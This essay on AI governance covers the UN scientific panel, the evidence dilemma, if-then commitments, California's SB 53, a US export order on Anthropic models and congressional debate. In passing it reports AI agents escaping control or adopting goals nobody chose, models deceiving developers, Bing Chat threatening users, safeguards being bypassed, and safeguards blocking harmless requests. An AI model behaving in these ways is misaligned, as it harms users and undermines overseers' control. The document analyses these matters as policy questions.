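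Ressa had defended the need for broad agreement at the launch. She said that people from 40 different backgrounds do not drift towards the most alarming claim, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum that all the members agreed on.

This is a good reason to take the report's warnings seriously, but it is overstated. According to the report itself, members need not agree on every point. Members can object to a sentence for being too reassuring as easily as for being too alarming, so the final text may express more concern than some members feel and less than others do. Consensus can also keep alarming results out of a report's headline findings, as it did with the IPCC's sea-level estimates in 2007.

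The panel plays down disagreement more on some subjects than on others. The economic forecasts it reports range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with sharply falling wages. It is much less open about the future of AI itself, describing a single path from today's agents to "self-improving" systems in the long term, with no probabilities. Yet Bengio said at the launch that progress might stall or accelerate and that nobody knows which. The Safety Report covers this uncertainty better, with four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to acceleration.

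Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns about companies testing their own products but relies on evidence from those companies and organisations close to them. For example, the panel's account of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found flaws in widely used software, draws heavily on information from Anthropic.

The panel could reply that only Anthropic and a select group of partner organisations had access to the model, so there was little fully independent evidence to cite. Some company claims, such as the discovery of a software flaw, are also easy for outside experts to check. Mozilla, which used the model on its Firefox browser, reported that advanced models helped raise its monthly security fixes from 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. A company's assurance that its model is safe is much harder for outsiders to check, because a test can miss a danger. The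 panel could help readers by marking which findings outsiders have confirmed.

The third complaint is that the panel puts catastrophic risk and the most advanced models first, and gives less space to the harms and inequalities that existing AI causes. This seems overstated. Most of the eight parts of the chapter on the main evidence are about present harms, access to AI or the concentration of power, and the executive summary's discussion of risks begins with child abuse images, deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots. But the panel does not explain how it chose what it calls "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, whereas Bengio's other team gave its reasons for dropping bias and copyright.

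There is no good reply to the complaint about the panel's funding and its members' interests. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from a technology fortune, but its report gives no amounts or conditions and includes no declarations of members' interests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Publishing the declarations would take little effort, and the European Medicines Agency already does this for its experts.

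### Neutrality and concentrated power

The panel aims for a "balanced" analysis, without undue optimism or pessimism. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, replies that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already political. The panel treats poorer countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the problem, and mentions remedies such as private investment in local data centres and Guterres's proposed global AI fund. But a country whose new data centre runs on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's models gets more AI without much more control over it. McNeil thinks that spreading AI quickly and reducing the power of the companies that make it are different goals, and that the UN pursues the first at the expense of the second.

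The panel itself makes part of this argument, warning that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its safeguards. It also discusses models that anyone can download. A country can run these on its own computers without the risk that a company will take them away, but companies also can't stop people from misusing them.

Governments, not the panel, set the aim of wider access. The General Assembly's resolution set up the Dialogue partly to close the "digital divides" between countries, and developing countries had pressed for a fair part in shaping AI. If the panel ignored this aim, it would be replacing governments' priorities with its own.

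McNeil also criticises the panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control of AI. The panel's mandate forbids such recommendations, but it also seems to rule out promoting the global fund. Once the panel had mentioned one remedy, it should have acted as Pielke's honest broker and presented others alongside it, such as public ownership of computing power or stronger competition law.

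### Four frames for the same findings

Most of these disputes come from a few broader ways of framing AI. The table compares four of them. Its third column gives a natural reading of the Hugging Face attack within each frame, not anyone's official position.

| Frame | Evidence that counts most | Reading of the attack | Policy favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Trends in capability, laboratory tests for deception, near misses | Training can give agents goals that nobody chose, and stronger agents may be harder to stop | Outside testing before release, limits on the most capable systems, an agreed slowdown |
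| Present harms and accountability | Documented injuries, court cases, audits, testimony from people affected | A company ran a dangerous test with poor safeguards and should answer for it | Liability, disclosure, legal duties for developers |
| "Normal technology" | How people and firms actually use AI, the history of earlier technologies | Ordinary security practices failed, and engineers can improve them | Resilience, incident reporting, rules for particular uses |
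| National competition | Each country's share of chips, computing power and leading models | A strategic industry has a weakness that a rival could exploit | Faster construction at home, export controls, few international limits |

The third frame takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that even if AI improves quickly, it will take decades to transform the economy, because firms, professions and laws change slowly. They think people can keep control of AI with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, arguing that this concentrates power and leaves everyone dependent on those companies' security.

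Their disagreement with people who fear a catastrophe is largely about facts, and evidence could narrow it. AI has improved very fast since the essay appeared, but the essay is mainly about how fast people adopt it, and the evidence on that is mixed. The UN panel cites research showing a 15% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but also Danish research that found almost no effect on jobs or wages.

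One assessment can include both views. Kapoor helped write the Safety Report, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. The UN panel, like the essay, distinguishes the invention of a technology from its spread, and points out that electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised their output. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack also gives two readings: the default one, that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and a more serious one, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

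People who focus on present harms disagree with both groups more about responsibility than about predictions. They can want a company to pay for an injury its chatbot caused without knowing whether AI will escape human control. They can often work with people who fear a catastrophe, because both want outside testing and public reports of incidents.

National competition is harder to reconcile with an international panel. McNeil sees the concentration of computing power in a few countries as a warning, but an American official may see the US share of 75% as a lead to protect. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The panel can't examine much of what worries such officials, because its mandate excludes military AI. More evidence about shared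 dangers might persuade them to cooperate, but it could also give them a reason to stay ahead.

### Should AI have its own IPCC?

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. The following year Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues proposed in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that the UN assess AI's effects broadly and that a separate, more independent report focus on the risks of advanced AI. Governments now have roughly this arrangement.

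Neither body has copied the IPCC's most distinctive feature, government approval of the summary, which would slow them down. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that a cycle at the UN's biodiversity panel takes about three. A cycle of the IPCC's length that began when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would end in late 2028 at the earliest.

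Working fast also has drawbacks. Ressa said the panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half and left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards. The report contains small errors that a longer review would probably have caught. The executive summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the full text gives this figure only for the United States and measures from 1940. The panel also describes the rise in Firefox's security fixes as 1,000%, although by its own numbers the rise was at least 1,300%.

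A disagreement over governments' role also shaped the panel. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding it, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. They could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not specify how the panel should set its own rules. At the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments decides such matters.

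Tucker and colleagues would not have governments approve the UN panel's summary, as they do the IPCC's, because they regard this as the IPCC's worst independence problem. They would have the panel publish submitted evidence and its responses to expert comments, state how sure it is of each finding, and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest. The IPCC has versions of most of these measures. They would make the report easier to check without giving governments a veto, though they would add some delay. The panel could reasonably use a full review for its annual report and a lighter one for urgent briefs.

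Even if the panel copied the IPCC's procedures, it would not have comparable evidence. Any government can measure the climate, and most climate research is public, whereas AI systems are commercial products and the companies that make them decide what outsiders may see. Beck and colleagues had already warned against treating one model of expert advice as a standard for every subject.

At the launch, an AFP reporter said that the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science and that this "didn't work". Bengio replied that scientists could still argue for policies as individuals, as he and Ressa both do. This approach keeps recommendations out of the panel's reports, but people who dislike the policies the co-chairs argue for may then distrust the reports too. Governments have no right to edit the panel's text, but they do have some power over the panel, because the General Assembly may decide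 whether to continue its mandate at a review during the session that begins in September 2027.

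## How much evidence should governments have before acting on AI risks?

Both international reports leave governments to decide when the evidence is strong enough to act on. AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call an *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

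David Collingridge, of Aston University in Britain, described a similar "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite the dilemma often neglect Collingridge's advice on escaping it. He wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, which meant keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs, and avoiding huge projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure. AI companies are doing roughly the opposite, having announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. The same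 advice could apply to regulation, since a government can drop a reporting requirement more easily than it can revive an industry it has banned.

### When is waiting cheaper?

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that acting now costs $C$ and prevents a loss $L$, and that the danger is real with probability $p$. If the danger is real and the government waits, harm comes before proof with probability $q$. Otherwise proof comes first, and the government pays $C$ and prevents the loss after all. The expected cost of waiting is

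$$p\,[\,qL + (1-q)\,C\,]$$

and waiting is cheaper when this is less than $C$.

Suppose that acting now on a possible danger brings a loss $C$ of 1, and that a real danger brings a loss $L$ of 100 if the government acts too late. Let the probability $p$ that the danger is real be 5%, and let $q$ be the probability that proof of a real danger would come too late. If $q$ is 0.1, the expected loss from waiting is 0.545, which is less than 1, so the government should wait. If $q$ is 0.3, the expected loss from waiting is 1.535, so it should act. The two choices are equally good when $q$ is about 0.19. Above that level, a government does better to act even if it is 95% sure that the danger is imaginary.

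After debating AI in 2023, worried forecasters gave a median probability of catastrophe of 20%, and sceptical forecasters gave 0.12%. With the same $C$ and $L$, the worried group should act whenever $q$ is above about 4%, while the sceptics should wait whatever $q$ is. But the catastrophe they were considering could cost far more than 100 times as much as any rule. If $L$ is 10,000 and $q$ is 0.3, the expected loss from waiting is 3.6 even at the sceptics' probability, so they should act too.

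Each term is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of framing.

| Term | Factual part | Part that depends on framing |
|---|---|---|
| $p$, chance that the danger is real | What AI systems can do, and what people would do with them | Which harm counts as "the danger" |
| $q$, chance that harm comes before proof | How fast the harm develops and how fast researchers can detect it | What counts as proof, and who has to supply it |
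| $L$, loss if nobody acts | How many people would suffer, and how badly | How to compare deaths, lost rights and lost income, and whether to count future generations |
| $C$, cost of acting | Money, delay and forgone benefits | Whose costs matter, and whether a rival country's gain is one of them |

The model assumes that early and late action both work perfectly and cost the same, and that waiting itself costs nothing. Changing these assumptions can reverse the answer. If the technology becomes entrenched, as Collingridge feared, late action costs more. In the example where $q$ is 0.1, waiting becomes the worse choice once late action costs more than about 11 times as much as early action.

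Doubt about whether a rule would work is a reason to wait. Suppose that any action, early or late, prevents only half the loss. If $q$ is 0.3, acting now costs 3.5 on average and waiting costs about 3.3. The evidence dilemma is partly about which measures work, because a government can be right about the danger and still gain little by acting before anyone knows what would reduce it.

When people disagree this much about $p$, a single expected cost may not persuade anyone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions an alternative that climate planners use, called robust decision making. Planners test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most. Nobody has tested this method much on the most capable AI systems.

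### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a technology investor, argued that governments should rely on existing regulation until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful, because forecasters have no past cases to calibrate them against.

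These objections have some merit. Legislators who write rules for imagined systems may misjudge what the real ones will do, and an invented value of $p$ should not justify an expensive law. But a government that declines to estimate $p$ must still choose whether to act. If it waits, it is betting that $p$ and $q$ are low enough to make waiting worthwhile.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes these critics and replies that demanding too much evidence before acting can make evidence harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Companies also have a reason not to investigate, since lawyers commonly advise them to avoid putting dangers in writing, where an opponent in court might find them.

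Developers can fairly easily train a chatbot not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler biases, which are harder to measure, remain in how it describes people. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. In the model, all this raises $q$, because the danger can grow while the people best placed to prove it have little reason to look for evidence.

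### Do the historical precedents fit?

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries to create doubt. They print three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess which is about AI. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one is from the physicist Fred Singer's 1990 paper against climate action, and one is from Lofgren's letter. The quotations do sound alike, but that is weak support for the comparison, because people also ask for more evidence when they really need it.

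By 1965 the Surgeon General's committee had reported on smoking, and researchers could count the deaths it caused. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that scientists had known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century. There is no comparable record for mass deaths caused by AI, so Lofgren's statement may have been both sincere and accurate. The tobacco analogy better fits harms that already have victims, such as AI-assisted fraud.

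In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) accepts the analogy but notes that some leaders of AI companies publicise the dangers of their own technology. One cynical explanation is that they want regulators to depend on them for advice. Hiscott also cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them. These ties are a reason to want independent research, though the figure does not distinguish a small grant from a career in the industry.

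Parson's comparison of many technologies is more useful than any single precedent. He concludes that Collingridge was too pessimistic, because societies have controlled many risks well despite poor knowledge or weak controls. Nobody could reliably calculate the chance of a nuclear meltdown or an air crash, but a small number of competent organisations ran the reactors and aircraft, and almost everyone agreed that they should build in several layers of protection. Governments could control gene-splicing research through its funding.

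Parson found that risks were harder to manage when scientists had only just discovered how the harm occurred, when the harm depended heavily on how people chose to use a technology, or when the technology was hard to define. He gives AI as an example of a poorly defined technology. Advanced AI resembles nuclear power in that few organisations can build the leading systems. But governments and companies do not agree on strict control, private companies fund most of the work, and anyone can copy a model once its developer releases it for download.

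The nuclear case also shows that caution can cause deaths. Parson cites an estimate that radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster will eventually kill about 4,000 people, and another that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. If fear of accidents kept coal plants running where reactors could have replaced them, many of the coal deaths belong in $C$. Delaying an AI system that could help find new medicines might also lead to deaths.

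The response to ozone depletion is probably the best precedent for early action. Even there, the cost of acting was low at first, because makers of spray cans already had substitutes for CFCs.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' main proposal avoids much of this argument by separating two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. *Process* rules govern how developers do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules can supply the missing evidence.

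The paper lists 15 goals. Governments would set up institutes to study AI and require developers to register their most advanced systems. Developers would document each system's intended behaviour, computing power, security and shutdown procedures. They would assess its risks, have outsiders do so too, explain how they plan to reduce the risks, and monitor the system after release. The authorities would see these documents in full and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors, so a company that avoided writing things down would look worse. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the goals, and the United States and Britain one each.

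The model shows why this could be worthwhile. When $q$ is 0.3, acting costs 1 and waiting costs 1.535. Suppose reporting rules cost 0.1 and reduce $q$ to 0.1 by exposing dangers sooner. Waiting then costs 0.645 in total, less than either original option. These figures are invented, and the rules would help only if someone competent read the reports and the government were willing to act on them.

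In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors called for "evidence-based" policy, arguing that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues thought the proposals were too vague, and objected that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. By 2025, Bommasani and a larger group that included Narayanan had made more specific proposals and listed their outside interests. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about safety, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal action. They also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited demands for evidence.

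The two sides now agree on most of what governments should do first. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers from many countries similarly ask policymakers to set up reporting by the leading developers. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much evidence governments need before imposing a ban or requiring a licence.

Critics worry that process rules burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded legislators. This is a good reply, but it makes process rules sound more neutral than they are, because someone has to decide what counts as a "serious incident". A form that covers attempts to build weapons but not wrongly refused loans will produce evidence for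 one view of the problem.

### Commitments that depend on a measured capability

Governments and companies could also agree in advance on what evidence would make them act. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop this approach, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. People who expect the capability next year can accept this, and so can sceptics who never expect it, since they think the commitment will require little more than some testing.

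Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. The imagined attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment takes effect if the model would give this person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then release the model only if determined users consistently fail to get this help from it. The developer must also store the model securely enough that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it.

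Testing directly whether an AI model can help novices make a biological weapon would mean letting them try. Evaluators therefore mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes might still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023 and applied stricter safeguards under it in May 2025. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic had applied the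 safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty about the risk was a weak basis for asking other companies or governments to act.

Anthropic's new policy no longer commits the company to pausing if safeguards are not ready. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, report two of the company's reasons. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful competitors could take the lead, and a threshold that triggers expensive measures gives a company an incentive not to admit crossing it. Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They still think it better for a company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They also welcome the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time, although these rely largely on the company's own judgement.

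Even a perfect test would not settle which threshold to use, and choosing one reopens the dispute over framing. Replacing Karnofsky's 10% with 1% would make the commitment take effect sooner, and no experiment can show which figure is right. He also leaves open how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Other industries have set such thresholds explicitly. Ziosi and colleagues note that American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI companies, by contrast, mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, which is only a rough guide to how likely it is to hurt anyone.

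Companies also differ over what to compare a new model with. Some use human experts, some their own previous model and some a competitor's. If a company compares each model only with its previous one, and each is 10% riskier than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high.

Anthropic's new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has a similar problem. It applies to a model that could produce two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but this estimate can't be compared directly with the threshold because METR used a more recent baseline.

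The choice of which dangers get a threshold matters as much as the numbers. Karnofsky says these commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. A company could therefore keep every promise while its products discriminated against job applicants for years. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 developers promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), however, nobody has published a set of thresholds that everyone accepts.

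The blog post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a different objection. It describes commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI seemed to deceive its developers. AI models have since done this or come close, and companies have carried on. Companies never made those promises, and people in 2020 might have chosen poor warning signs. But the example shows how easily people can redefine a danger once it arrives.

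Setting a threshold in advance still has the advantage that people can argue about it before they know whose product it will delay, much as the Red Book committee wanted agencies to choose their assumptions before assessing a particular chemical. The 1977 Clean Air Act clause on ozone also set a threshold in advance, and an environmental group could sue to enforce it. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to drop its commitment to pause by publishing a new version of its own policy.

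## When have findings about AI changed government decisions?

No American law specifies in advance what evidence about advanced AI would require the government to act. The 1977 clause did this for ozone, but for AI, officials and legislators decide case by case. Since 2025, California has passed a law after an expert report, and the federal government has shut off two AI models because of a single finding. Congress has debated AI for years without regulating the most advanced systems, and the United Nations has set up a forum to discuss its own panel's report.

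### California's report and SB 53

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he agreed with its author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and was not based on evidence. He asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to lead a study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the results in June 2025.

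They found that evidence for the worst risks was growing but inconclusive, and that the companies had the most complete information. Since the veto, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one evaluation, and OpenAI had said its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Yet experts' estimates of how far away the dangers were ranged from months to decades.

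The report took no position on any bill. To produce better evidence, it recommended rules on disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, evaluation by outsiders and reporting of harmful incidents. It also argued that governments need not wait for observed harm, just as people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. One of its historical cases was a program that a graduate student released in 1988 to count the computers on the internet. The program spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had long known about the weaknesses it exploited, but by then the internet's basic design was hard to change.

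This framing made a compromise easier. Critics of SB 1047 had used the idea of marginal risk, the danger that AI adds, to argue for relying on existing law. Bommasani and colleagues used the same idea to decide what a new law should cover. People on both sides of the argument over evidence, including Bengio and Narayanan, reviewed the draft.

Wiener incorporated the findings into a new bill, SB 53. Two technology trade groups opposed it, and the state chamber of commerce and others wanted amendments. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a considerably stronger bill than the one Newsom signed on 29 September. The committee's second analysis, in September, lists what legislators had cut "to address opposition concerns".

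| | Summer 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year from 2030 | No audit, but developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
| Annual revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Assessments of risk from models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
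| Changes to which companies the law covers | Attorney General could make them | A state department advises the legislature |
| Loss of control that developers must report | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | If it causes death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The last change broadened the law, but the others weakened it. The resulting law mostly requires disclosure and sets no safety standard that a model has to meet. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise the results when they release a model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law leaves gaps that the earlier version would have covered. For example, if an AI agent escaped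 its developer's control and cost another company money but hurt nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it, unless the agent had also deceived the developer or done enormous damage.

The report's influence is easiest to see in the idea of marginal risk. The law ignores dangerous information from a model if people can already find it elsewhere in much the same form. The committee also quoted the report at length to justify its rules on disclosure. The first International AI Safety Report reached California partly by this route, because Bommasani and colleagues built on its account of the evidence and the committee then cited both. (The committee cited *AI 2027* too, in a footnote on when AI might match human abilities.)

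Officials described the link between the working group's report and SB 53 in different terms. Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *What They Are Saying* that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the working group, while the committee said it incorporated "some" of them. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) called the law "responsive to" the report. In the same announcement, the three scholars said the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report, which is a fair description because the law does not require audits.

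However, Wiener might have produced a similar law anyway. According to Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law*, he introduced SB 53 in February 2025, before the working group had published even a draft. SB 1047 had already included safety protocols, audits and whistleblower protection. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, credits a "multi-year campaign" in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill, and Newsom's office pointed to the federal government's failure to act.

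The timing still suggests that the report mattered. Wiener added the main disclosure duties in July, weeks after the final report, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested at the time that the report may have given him "the green light". The legislature had already shown it would pass a stronger law, so the obstacle was Governor Newsom. The report gave him an answer to his own objection and made it easier for him to sign. Industry pressure seems to explain the cuts better than any change in the evidence.

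One of the missing recommendations returned a year later in SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026. The law sets up a system of voluntary AI assessments by independent organisations. Senator Jerry McNerney's office credited the report in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but also mentioned that week's alarming news about AI.

### The export order against Anthropic

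In June 2026 a much smaller finding had a faster effect. Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking abilities. On 9 June it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the American and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat those safeguards. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the US government had approved the release.

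Three days after the release, the government reversed course, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its more powerful counterpart, Mythos 5, without a licence. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Anthropic said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around one of the safeguards. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

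Lutnick and Anthropic read the finding differently. Anthropic asked what the technique would add to an attacker's abilities. The demonstration it had reviewed found only a few simple software flaws, all of them already known, and other public models could find them too. In his letter, Lutnick focused on who might use the models and named military intelligence services in China and Russia as a concern.

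The two readings are compatible, because a harmless demonstration can be evidence of a deeper weakness, especially when it comes within days of a release. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a much broader way around the safeguards. But the order did not fit the weakness well, since an American criminal could exploit that weakness as easily as a foreign spy could.

Anthropic also objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and said that no company could release a new model if one narrow weakness were enough to have it withdrawn. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a transparent process based on technical facts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

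The government first let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had built new safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that, according to Anthropic, testers from the Commerce Department's AI centre had called them "extraordinarily strong". The safeguards also caught some harmless requests. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that an older model would temporarily handle some routine programming tasks.

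The new tests probably helped end the suspension, but so did bargaining. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. In the withdrawal notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The stronger safeguards suited both sides because Lutnick could say that the risk had fallen, and Anthropic could restore its service without conceding that the original finding was serious.

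Politics may explain some of this. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. The finding could have been a pretext for punishing it further, but a government that wanted only to hurt Anthropic could have withheld its approval on 9 June. The government was also cautious with a competitor. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

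The finding almost certainly affected the timing, since the government had approved the model three days earlier. So little evidence was enough because the executive branch had broad power to act. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Others doubted that the law applied, because Anthropic's customers use its models remotely and the company does not normally export them. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to. OSHA, by contrast, had to show a significant risk before it could lower the limit on benzene. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* quotes Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under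 President George W. Bush, on the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

### Congress and the Hugging Face break-in

Congress had heard about the risks of advanced AI long before the summer of 2026. Bengio told a Senate subcommittee about them in July 2023, and the two editions of the International AI Safety Report set out the evidence at length. Neither edition led to a federal law on the most advanced models.

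Part of the reason is that lawmakers often heard the warnings as part of another argument. In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why America must lead in AI. In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the chairman described a new Cold War with AI at its centre. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate AI escaping human control, and warned that China was making an all-out push to build such systems.

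One witness, Mark Beall, described two separate races, one between the United States and China for commercial and military advantage, and another by humanity against time to avoid losing control of superintelligence. He wanted Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control, and to consider limited talks with China. Another witness, Thomas Mahnken, warned that the United States could lose to China if fear made it slow down. Someone could accept both men's facts and still conclude that the United States should go faster.

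Lawmakers did not agree on which AI problem mattered most. AP reports that at a House roundtable in April 2026, one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about models that might refuse military orders on moral grounds. Representative Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the race to build AI might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits.

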